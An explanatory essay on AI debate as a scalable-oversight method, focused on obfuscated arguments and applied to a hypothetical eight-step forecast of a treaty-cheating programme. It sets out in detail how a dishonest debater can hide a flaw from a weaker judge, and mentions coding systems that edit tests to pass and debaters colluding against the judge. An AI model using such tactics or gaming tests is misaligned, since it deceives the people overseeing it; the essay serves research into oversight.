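# Obfuscated arguments in AI debates over multi-step geopolitical forecasts

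## AI debate and forecasts built from steps

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which has won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to get reliable answers from systems whose work people cannot check directly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and it already arises in ordinary use. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of debate, gives the example of AI systems that write software, which often edit the tests to always pass and leave the problem unsolved when their training environment is slightly misconfigured. A supervisor who looks only at the test results then rewards the wrong behaviour.

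The same difficulty is worse for geopolitical forecasts. An official who asks an AI system whether a treaty will hold gets a probability and a long string of reasons, but has no test to run. Researchers have published little on debate over such forecasts. Most results on debate concern questions with known answers, and applying those results to geopolitics requires a further inference.

### How a debate runs

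In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who may be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't require either one to defend a falsehood. Fixed roles still make the analysis easier. The honest debater defends the answer it believes is best, and the dishonest debater defends one it believes is wrong. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, a system that learns to win will learn to be honest.

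Whether debate works depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. In their example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge does not survey beaches, prices and climates, because each debater looks for the best available objection and together they identify the line of argument that decides the answer.

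Debaters handle larger questions by recursion. One debater breaks its claim into smaller subclaims and gives a rule by which they support the claim (the subclaims and the rule together are called a decomposition). The opponent chooses the subclaim it thinks is false, and the first debater then breaks up only that one. This continues until the judge can decide what is left. Irving and colleagues showed this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent names that half, the first debater splits it again, and so on. About thirty halvings reduce a range of a billion numbers to a single number, which the judge tests. With some addition and one primality check, the judge has in effect verified a count that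 would have taken far too long to make.

Debate has a formal counterpart in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only over an astronomical length of time. Irving and colleagues offered this result as an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

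Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, described the logic of debate on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a walk down a tree. One debater has the whole tree of claims in mind, and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent picks the worst leaf it can find and that leaf is sound, the judge has grounds to trust the rest of the tree. This inference fails if the tree has a flaw that the opponent cannot find. That can happen with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a wrong conclusion, containing a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate.

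In their first, deliberately simple experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge. It tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. So honesty had an advantage, at least in this game. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, so every dispute ended in a fact that the judge could see. Irving and colleagues said that debate needs this, noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

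### Training a system and checking its advice

The 2018 proposal is mainly a method of training. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and over many debates the systems learn to give answers that survive attack. After training, the developer can use the answer without the argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work at Google DeepMind that follows this plan. One system proposes a solution, a second attacks it, and at deployment the developers use only the proposer's first response. The critic may exaggerate or even lie during training, as long as the proposer ends up giving correct answers.

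Debate can also be used to check a single piece of advice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems. A government with one decision to make would presumably want to use debate this way, but this use is harder to justify. Barnes told AXRP that the transcript of one debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two systems that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They would first train the systems for debate, while collusion is still unlikely, and afterwards sometimes run a full debate on a live question. The credibility of a one-off debate about a treaty would therefore depend heavily on this earlier training.

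### Why forecasters multiply

Forecasters often handle an unfamiliar event by splitting it into steps. In March 2022, with war under way in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk that a person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within the next month. Its simple model has four steps:

- NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war within the month: 0.00067.
- Given that, a nuclear weapon hits central London: 0.18.
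- Given that, the person has not managed to leave beforehand: 0.25.
- Given all of this, the person dies: 0.78.

The product is about 0.000024, or 24 in a million.

The probabilities multiply because each one applies only to the cases left by the previous step. In a million versions of that month, 670 have a nuclear war. London is hit in 18% of those, or about 121. The person is still in the city in a quarter of the 121, about 30, and dies in 78% of the 30, about 24. Each fraction must therefore be a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. On these figures, the unconditional probability of a strike on London is about 121 in a million. A forecaster who multiplied that number by 0.00067 would count the rarity of nuclear war twice.

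In general, for steps S₁ to Sₙ:

P(all steps happen) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact and does not require the steps to be independent, but it does not determine which steps to use. Samotsvety's forecasters disagreed about this. Some wanted to break the strike on London into several steps, while others preferred to start with a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO and only then ask about nuclear weapons.

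A chain is a forecast that comes true only if every one of its steps does. The event at the end of a chain may also happen in some other way. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns a conditional probability to each premise of a long argument that ends in catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that the catastrophe could occur even if some of the premises were false, so estimates based on them are lower bounds on its probability.

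### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters often start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, when estimating each step's probability. Russia and NATO have never fought a nuclear war. Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety counted 69 years without one, starting in 1953, and applied Laplace's rule, a standard correction for records too short to justify a probability of zero. The rule gives 1 in 71, or about 1.4% a year. Sempere then halved the result, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate. This gives roughly 0.0006 a month, close to the group's figure for the first step.

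Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

The Brier score measures the error of each forecast. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives 0.18 for the same forecast. Under either version, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they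 believe.

### A hypothetical treaty

In an invented example, State A is deciding whether to sign a treaty that puts large AI data centres under international inspection. Its leaders ask an AI adviser whether State B will gain a decisive hidden lead in AI within five years if State A signs.

The treaty could resemble the agreements that govern nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under these agreements, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors regularly verify the declarations through on-site measurements and surveillance. State B would have to get around a similar system. The adviser splits the danger into eight steps and, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives each a conditional probability of 0.85.

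| Step | Probability that the chain has held so far |
|---|---|
| 1. B's leaders decide to cheat | 85% |
| 2. They fund a secret programme | 72% |
| 3. The programme obtains unregistered chips | 61% |
| 4. It builds a site | 52% |
| 5. It powers the site unnoticed | 44% |
| 6. It escapes the inspectors | 38% |
| 7. It escapes A's intelligence services | 32% |
| 8. It turns its work into a decisive lead | 27% |

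Each of the eight steps is likely, but the chance that all of them hold is only 27%. Each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, as the rule requires. The seventh, for instance, is the chance that A's intelligence services miss a site that inspectors have already missed, which may well be higher than their chance of missing a hidden site in general. The 27% covers only this route to a lead. Small changes to all eight figures also change the result a lot, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

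Irving and colleagues did not discuss such forecasts, but their procedure can be applied to them fairly easily. Suppose that one debater defends the 27% and a dishonest one argues that the lead is more likely than not. The honest debater picks the step where it thinks the other's figure is most inflated, say the fifth, and the dishonest debater has to break that figure down into smaller questions, such as how much electricity the site would draw, whether B could generate it there, and whether the waste heat would show in satellite images. Some of these questions can be answered with arithmetic or a document that the judge can read. Others, such as how much risk of exposure B's leaders would tolerate, are answered with another probability.

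Irving and colleagues offered a partial answer in their 2018 paper for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only where its advocate has overstated it. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work. They also warned about simulations in which chance enters at every step. A dishonest debater could choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural debate protocol for this case and left the problem open. A five-year forecast of another state's conduct closely resembles such a simulation.

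### Why the question has no answer key

A researcher can check the judge's verdict on a mathematics problem against the solution, but the treaty question has no known answer when A's leaders must decide, most obviously because the five years have not yet passed. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and Sudhir (2024) say the basic difficulty in evaluating any forecaster is that the truth becomes known only in the future.

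Waiting might not help with the treaty question either, because it is conditional on A's signature. If A declines to sign, a site like GJ Open would void the question and score nobody. If A signs, its leaders never observe the same five years without the treaty, so they cannot tell how much the signature changed. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) observe that questions about the causal effect of a policy can rarely be resolved objectively, and that the wording of such questions can mislead. Forecasters may expect more deaths in a pandemic if a government mandates masks, even when they believe that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when the outbreak is bad. The treaty question has the same problem. A is more likely to sign when relations with B are good, and B is probably less inclined to cheat then. A low forecast of cheating given a signature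 might therefore reflect the good relations more than the effect of signing.

Secrecy makes the forecast even harder to score. Several of the eight steps require B to go unnoticed, so five quiet years would be as consistent with B never having cheated as with B running a programme that is still hidden. A decisive lead would presumably come to light eventually, but if an attempt failed, A might never learn which step had failed, and without that information nobody can score the steps individually.

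Even a clear outcome would show little about the quality of the advice. If no lead appears, the adviser's 27% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.07, while a rival's 10% forecast gets a better score of 0.01, even if the adviser reasoned better.

When A's leaders decide, they have a probability and the argument behind it, but they still have to choose how much risk to accept. Governments faced that choice in the test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed over inspections. War on the Rocks describes their positions as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty they eventually signed did not ban underground tests.

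## How a long argument hides a flaw that neither debater can find

The prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues works because the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the error. Real debaters may not know, because they have limited computing power, unlike those in the theory. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and that they had no fix. Irving and others had already seen that perfect play might require impossible amounts of computation. Barnes and Christiano's new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the resulting arguments looked much like honest ones.

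### Human debates about physics

The finding came from experiments at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first stage, which ran through the second half of 2019, in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood physics argued over a question, one honestly for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. A judge who knew much less had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

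Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse people. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what the toys do, but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

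At first the debaters wrote free text, and the dishonest ones dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team then moved to structured rounds with recursion. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. The judge decided the debate based on the last round.

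In 2020 Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges came from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and had five minutes for the final round. To qualify, they had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but knew less than the debaters.

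An early case of the problem arose in 2019, when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, the judge would assume an argument was correct unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

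The perpetual motion argument gave Barnes a good reason to reject the conclusion, but it didn't help locate the bad step in an argument built from other concepts. Experts are often in this position. Barnes and Christiano write that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to that standard in a reasonable time using steps a layperson can check.

### What the argument trees looked like

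For several of the physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, Barnes and Christiano laid out whole dishonest arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Together, the dishonest answers to the questions below a node have to imply the dishonest answer at that node. The argument fails if any of these implications does not hold, or if any dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the failure without checking every node. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained it.

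For comparison, two partial trees for honest arguments were also long. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than 20 open nodes, and only one of its branches had reached an end point. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of those nodes and had to go back and restructure that part of the argument.

The two sides also disagreed very little at the end points, where the largest gap was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. A logarithmic scoring rule, which scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true, shows why the threshold is so high. If one debater says 99.99% and the other says 96%, the first scores about 0.04 points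 more than the second when the claim is true and about 6 points less when it is false. The judge should therefore prefer the first debater only if the claim is more than about 99.3% likely, and few people can tell 99.3% from 98% on a physics question they barely understand.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the same work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which proposes new rules against the tactic. They wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier work. The trees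 do show that such arguments can be written about ordinary physics, but not how often they mislead judges.

### Building an argument with a hidden flaw

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater has to defend an answer whether or not it is true. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough that it would help support the answer if the judge wrongly accepted it. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

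Suppose the dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a subclaim, and neither debater knows whether the subclaim is true. The mistake is in the subclaim if it is false, and otherwise in the step from the subclaim to the answer. The honest debater has to guess which part to attack, and the dishonest debater defends that part with another subclaim whose truth neither of them knows. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true, which is easy, or is allowed to assume many false claims.

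Formal logic makes the pattern exact. In logic, "A implies F" is false in only one case, when A is true and F is false. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. The debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

Claims 1 and 2 would together prove F. If A is true, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 is true because its premise is false. So exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

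At the second level, the debater picks two more statements, B and C, each with an even chance of being true whatever the truth about the others. It defends claim 1 with the first pair below and claim 2 with the second pair:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A
- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Each pair is a valid argument for the claim above it. There are four cases, each with a probability of 25%:

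| Case | The only false end claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |
| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |

In the top row, claim 1.1 has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. Claim 1.2 has a false premise, so it is true. "A implies F" is true because A is false, so 2.1 and 2.2, which both end in "A implies F", are also true. In the next row, B is false, so 1.1 is true. Claim 1.2 now has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is the false claim. The two rows in which A is true work the same way, with C in place of B and "A implies F" in place of A.

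The second level uses "B implies A" to help hide the flaw, though the plain statement B might seem more natural. If the debater defended A with B and "B implies A", a false B would add a new error to the tree even when A was true. In the version above, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false, so the tree never contains more than one error, however large it grows.

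### Ten levels

Each further level doubles the number of end claims, so after ten levels there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024, exactly one of which is false. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so an honest debater who guesses at every split reaches the false claim about once in a thousand debates. If the judge could check 50 different end claims at random, the chance that they include the false one would be 50/1,024, or about 5%, and the judge would have to check 512 to raise it to 50%.

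Both debaters know that F is false, but they don't know the answers to the smaller questions, such as whether A or B is true. The tactic depends on that ignorance, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest debater as unable to do better than random guessing. If the honest debater could pick the right side of each split 90% of the time, it would reach the false claim in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of debates. That is hundreds of times as often as it would by guessing, but it would still miss the flaw in most debates.

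An argument can also contain several errors that the opponent is unlikely to find. Barnes and colleagues worked through such a case in 2019, using a counting problem like the one about primes. The debaters know the true total for the whole range, but they can count exactly only within short intervals. For other intervals they use a rule of thumb that is right on average. The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by, say, 4, and splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. The rule of thumb is not accurate enough to reveal an excess of 2, so neither half looks wrong. The opponent picks a half at random, the dishonest debater splits the remaining excess again, and so on. After ten halvings the expected excess is 4/1,024, so the interval the debaters can finally count is very likely to match the claim.

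Each random choice between halves of the argument leaves about half of the remaining errors in the debate. Eight errors therefore fall to about one after three choices, and a thousand fall to about one after ten. If the debate continues for many more choices, the honest debater will probably end at a true claim.

### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano's best-known illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with about 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can easily multiply two such primes, but a conventional computer has no known practical way to recover them from the product. Rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI laboratory had found one, but Business Standard's *Explained* noted that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated it.

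A computer can still prove quickly that a number of this size is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. One way is to use the fact that if N is a prime above 2, then 2ᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, the result is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

Now suppose the debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, reports the result of such a test and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

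- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. To win the debate, it would have to break the encryption, because a debater that could reliably answer questions of this kind could factor the number by moving X and answering again, halving the range each time. A factor of RSA-2048 has about 1,024 binary digits, so roughly a thousand answers would find it.

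*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, extends the example from two ranges to many. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. Writing the list takes almost no computation, but the honest debater would have to search every interval.

The dishonest debater can also make this complaint about the honest debater's proof. Each side then claims that the other's argument contains a mistake but cannot say where it is.

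Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it is sound, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof would not be very long. A judge could also refuse to accept arguments that require an opponent to factor large numbers. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics trees, which contained nothing as easy to recognise. They also noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

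### What the judge sees

A judge may face a long argument whose conclusion depends on every step. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the conclusion. The other says there is probably a flaw somewhere but cannot point to it. The first debater could be honestly defending a true answer against a baseless accusation, or dishonestly defending a false answer against a correct accusation.

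Checking steps at random hardly helps the judge, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct. Suppose the judge starts out undecided about whether an argument is honest or obfuscated, checks 50 of its 1,024 end claims and finds nothing wrong. An honest argument always passes this test, but an obfuscated one passes about 95% of the time. The judge's confidence that the argument is honest should therefore rise only from 50% to just over 51%.

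The judge also can't reliably detect obfuscation by checking whether an argument departs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, because honest debaters have to depart from their own reasoning too. They often reach an answer through intuitions and shortcuts that the judge does not share, and in a debate they must either justify those shortcuts or replace them with longer arguments. Length is also an unreliable sign, as the two honest trees showed.

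The honest debater can also argue that its opponent should have been able to find any flaw in the honest argument. That would break the symmetry, as it might in the factoring case. Barnes and Christiano gave three reasons why this can fail: the claim may be untrue, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or it may know this from experience that it cannot convey to the judge. A reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the evidence might be a physicist's feeling that one approach to a problem is messy and another is clean. Barnes similarly told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, Barnes might find it fishy if someone avoided a simple argument from energy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. An argument can therefore succeed even if every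 expert finds it suspicious, as long as nobody can explain the suspicion to the judge.

The dishonest debater also does not need to win outright. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a procedure that keeps ending in draws is unusable.

### Why the earlier fixes were not enough

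Before they identified this problem, the researchers had changed the rules to defeat several other dishonest tactics, including the use of ambiguity. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, the debater claimed to have meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. If the opponent instead denied that the water would spill, the debater claimed to have meant the ice and the air together.

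The researchers introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their statements mean partway through an argument. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. It either gives one meaning, which exposes the false step, or gives inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge. The researchers couldn't copy human debaters, so they proposed substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

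Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to an argument, but an obfuscated argument can already be clear. In the logic example, every copy of the debater would say that A is true and that A implies F, and would mean the same thing each time, so the honest debater would still not know which statement to attack. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for anyone to read. But that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw in any argument once its meaning was fixed.

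Overconfidence was another problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much probability they had given to the truth and trained them to maximise their expected score. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 points less.

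The same rule protects much less well in the tree with 1,024 end claims. The honest debater gives a randomly picked end claim a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. If the dishonest debater again says 99.99%, its average loss is only about 0.001, more than sixty times smaller than before. In theory, the honest debater still scores slightly better, but a judge who misjudges one claim in a hundred would add far more noise than that difference.

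The researchers also added a conditioning rule, which lets debaters give a claim's probability on the assumption that other claims are true. An honest debater may know that A and B cannot both be true without knowing which is false. If it gives each a probability of 50% and the two are treated as independent, the chance that both are true works out to 25%. Under the conditioning rule, the debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B must be false if A is true. This states its position correctly but does not locate the error. In the large tree, the honest debater could say that the last end claim must be false if the other 1,023 are true. A judge who checks only that last claim will nearly always find it true, because the error is nearly always elsewhere.

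One of the 2020 rules can work against the honest debater. To stop dishonest debaters from repeatedly steering the debate into the same question, the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it chose where the debate went next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because it will reach the mistake, win the debate and recover the points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses points without finding a mistake. But an honest debater attacking an obfuscated argument usually does too, losing points at every level and ending at a true claim.

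## Why a forecast of many uncertain steps invites the tactic

Barnes thought people would need practice to write good obfuscated arguments about physics. A forecast with many uncertain steps already has most of the features of such an argument. Its conclusion depends on every step, most of the steps look reasonable, and a judge can check few of them. The reasons to expect obfuscated arguments in debates over forecasts come from arithmetic and from experiments on how people judge probabilities.

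### Small changes to every step

The adviser in the treaty example gave each of eight steps a conditional probability of 0.85. Slightly different figures give very different totals:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all eight |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 51% |

Honest analysts could easily differ by five points on any of these steps, and they may differ by much more without noticing. Heuer (1999) gives an example in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. An intelligence analyst had written in an article that a ceasefire was holding but could be broken within a week. The analyst and a colleague who had helped prepare the article believed they agreed, but when asked for a number, the analyst put the chance of a break at about 30% and the colleague put it at about 80%.

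Suppose A's leaders will sign the treaty only if the risk is below one in three. They will sign if each step has a probability of 0.85 and refuse if each has a probability of 0.90. They can't determine from past cases which figure is right, because distinguishing a rate of 85% from one of 90% with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 200 comparable cases, and there have been fewer than 200 secret AI programmes.

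The overall probability changes so much because proportional errors multiply. Raising one step from 0.85 to 0.90 multiplies the product by about 1.06, and doing this for eight steps multiplies it by about 1.58. If each of n steps is off by the same small percentage, the product is off by about n times that percentage. The newer rules of prover-estimator debate depend on stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly, and a long chain may well lack this property.

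A dishonest debater can also make each exaggeration smaller by splitting the forecast into more steps, which makes the forecast look more careful as well. To defend a total of 50% where 27% is right, it has to claim about 0.917 for each of eight steps, which is 6.7 percentage points too high. If it first splits every step into two equally likely parts, the right figure for each of the sixteen parts is about 0.922 and it has to claim 0.958, which is 3.6 points too high. With thirty-two parts, each claim only has to be 1.8 points too high.

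### One wrong step, or every step slightly wrong

A chain can be wrong in two quite different ways, and only one of them is an obfuscated argument in the strict sense.

Suppose that seven of the adviser's figures are right, but that the programme's chance of obtaining unregistered chips is really 0.45. The true total is then 14%, about half the adviser's 27%. The honest debater may have good grounds for thinking 27% too high, perhaps because few states have kept a programme of this size hidden for long, and still not know which step is wrong. A guess would be right one time in eight, or one time in thirty-two if the opponent has split each step into four and the error lies in one of the parts. A debater with better information could still show the judge where the error is.

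Now suppose that the dishonest debater claims 0.917 for every step where 0.85 is right. The total is again badly wrong, at 50% instead of 27%, but no single step stands out as the error. Even if the honest debater understands exactly what its opponent has done, it might have nothing to show the judge except a seven-point disagreement on each step.

Recursion makes this second kind of error harder to see. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent could trace the whole error to a single number. When the exaggeration is spread evenly over eight steps, any one step contains only an eighth of it. If the debaters then break that step into three equally likely parts, the dishonest debater has to claim about 97% for each part where about 95% is right, and the judge has to choose between two close estimates.

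Scoring helps as little here as it did in the tree with 1,024 end claims. If the outcomes were known, the dishonest debater would lose about 0.11 points on average under the logarithmic rule for saying 50% when the right figure for the whole chain is 27%, but only about 0.02 points for saying 91.7% about a single step.

More computing power or a better-informed opponent might expose a single wrong step but would do little about an error spread across all the steps, because a reasonable person could believe each figure. The honest debater would have to persuade the judge that the figures are too high as a group, presumably by comparing the combined figure with something outside the chain, such as a base rate. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest figures are all a little too low, and the judge cannot easily tell which side is slightly distorting its figures. A debater can also combine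 the two methods by exaggerating most where the evidence is worst.

### Steps that depend on each other

The adviser's total of 27% is right only if each 0.85 is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. If 0.85 is instead the probability of each step taken alone, the chance that all eight happen could be anything from 0 to 85%.

The upper limit is 85% because every future in which all eight steps happen includes the least likely step, so the whole chain can't be more likely than that step. The chain reaches this limit if the steps either all happen or all fail to happen, so that the same 85 futures out of 100 contain all eight.

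For the lower limit, count the failures. Each step fails in 15 futures out of 100. If the failures never overlap, the first six steps fail in 90 different futures, and the seventh can fail in the remaining ten and in five of the others. Every future now contains at least one failure, so the chain never comes true, wherever the failures of the eighth step fall. In general, for steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

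max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps happen) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. With only six steps at 0.85 each, the lower limit would be 10%, and with seven or more it is zero.

Real cases will rarely come near either limit, but ordinary dependence between steps is enough to change the advice. Suppose there is a 75% chance that B is determined and well organised. If so, each step has a 95% chance of success; if not, each has a 55% chance. Within either case, the steps are independent. Each step taken alone still has a probability of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85, but the chance that all eight succeed is 0.75 × 0.95⁸ + 0.25 × 0.55⁸, or about 50%. The conditional probabilities rise from 0.85 at the first step to about 0.94 by the fifth, because each success is evidence that B is determined and well organised.

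So a dishonest debater could accept 0.85 for every step taken alone and still nearly double the total. The argument would then be about how closely the steps are connected, which nobody can observe directly and which depends partly on how much of the evidence for different steps comes from the same sources. The debater could also raise the total because B might be well organised when the adviser's figures already take the earlier steps into account, which would count the same consideration twice. A judge who sees only 0.85 can't tell whether it already accounts for the earlier steps.

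Experts have trouble distinguishing the two even when they try. Lanir and Kahneman (2006), in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, describe an exercise they ran for Israel's foreign minister during talks between Egypt and Israel. The 19 participants were intelligence analysts from the foreign ministry, academic experts and mid-level officials. In interviews averaging three hours, they judged the probability of each of 22 events, including war, an oil boycott and changes of regime, if the talks succeeded and if they failed in various ways. They received elaborate instructions on conditional probability. For one part of the exercise, these even included a warning that if something they thought very unlikely happened, their view of the situation was probably wrong and needed revising.

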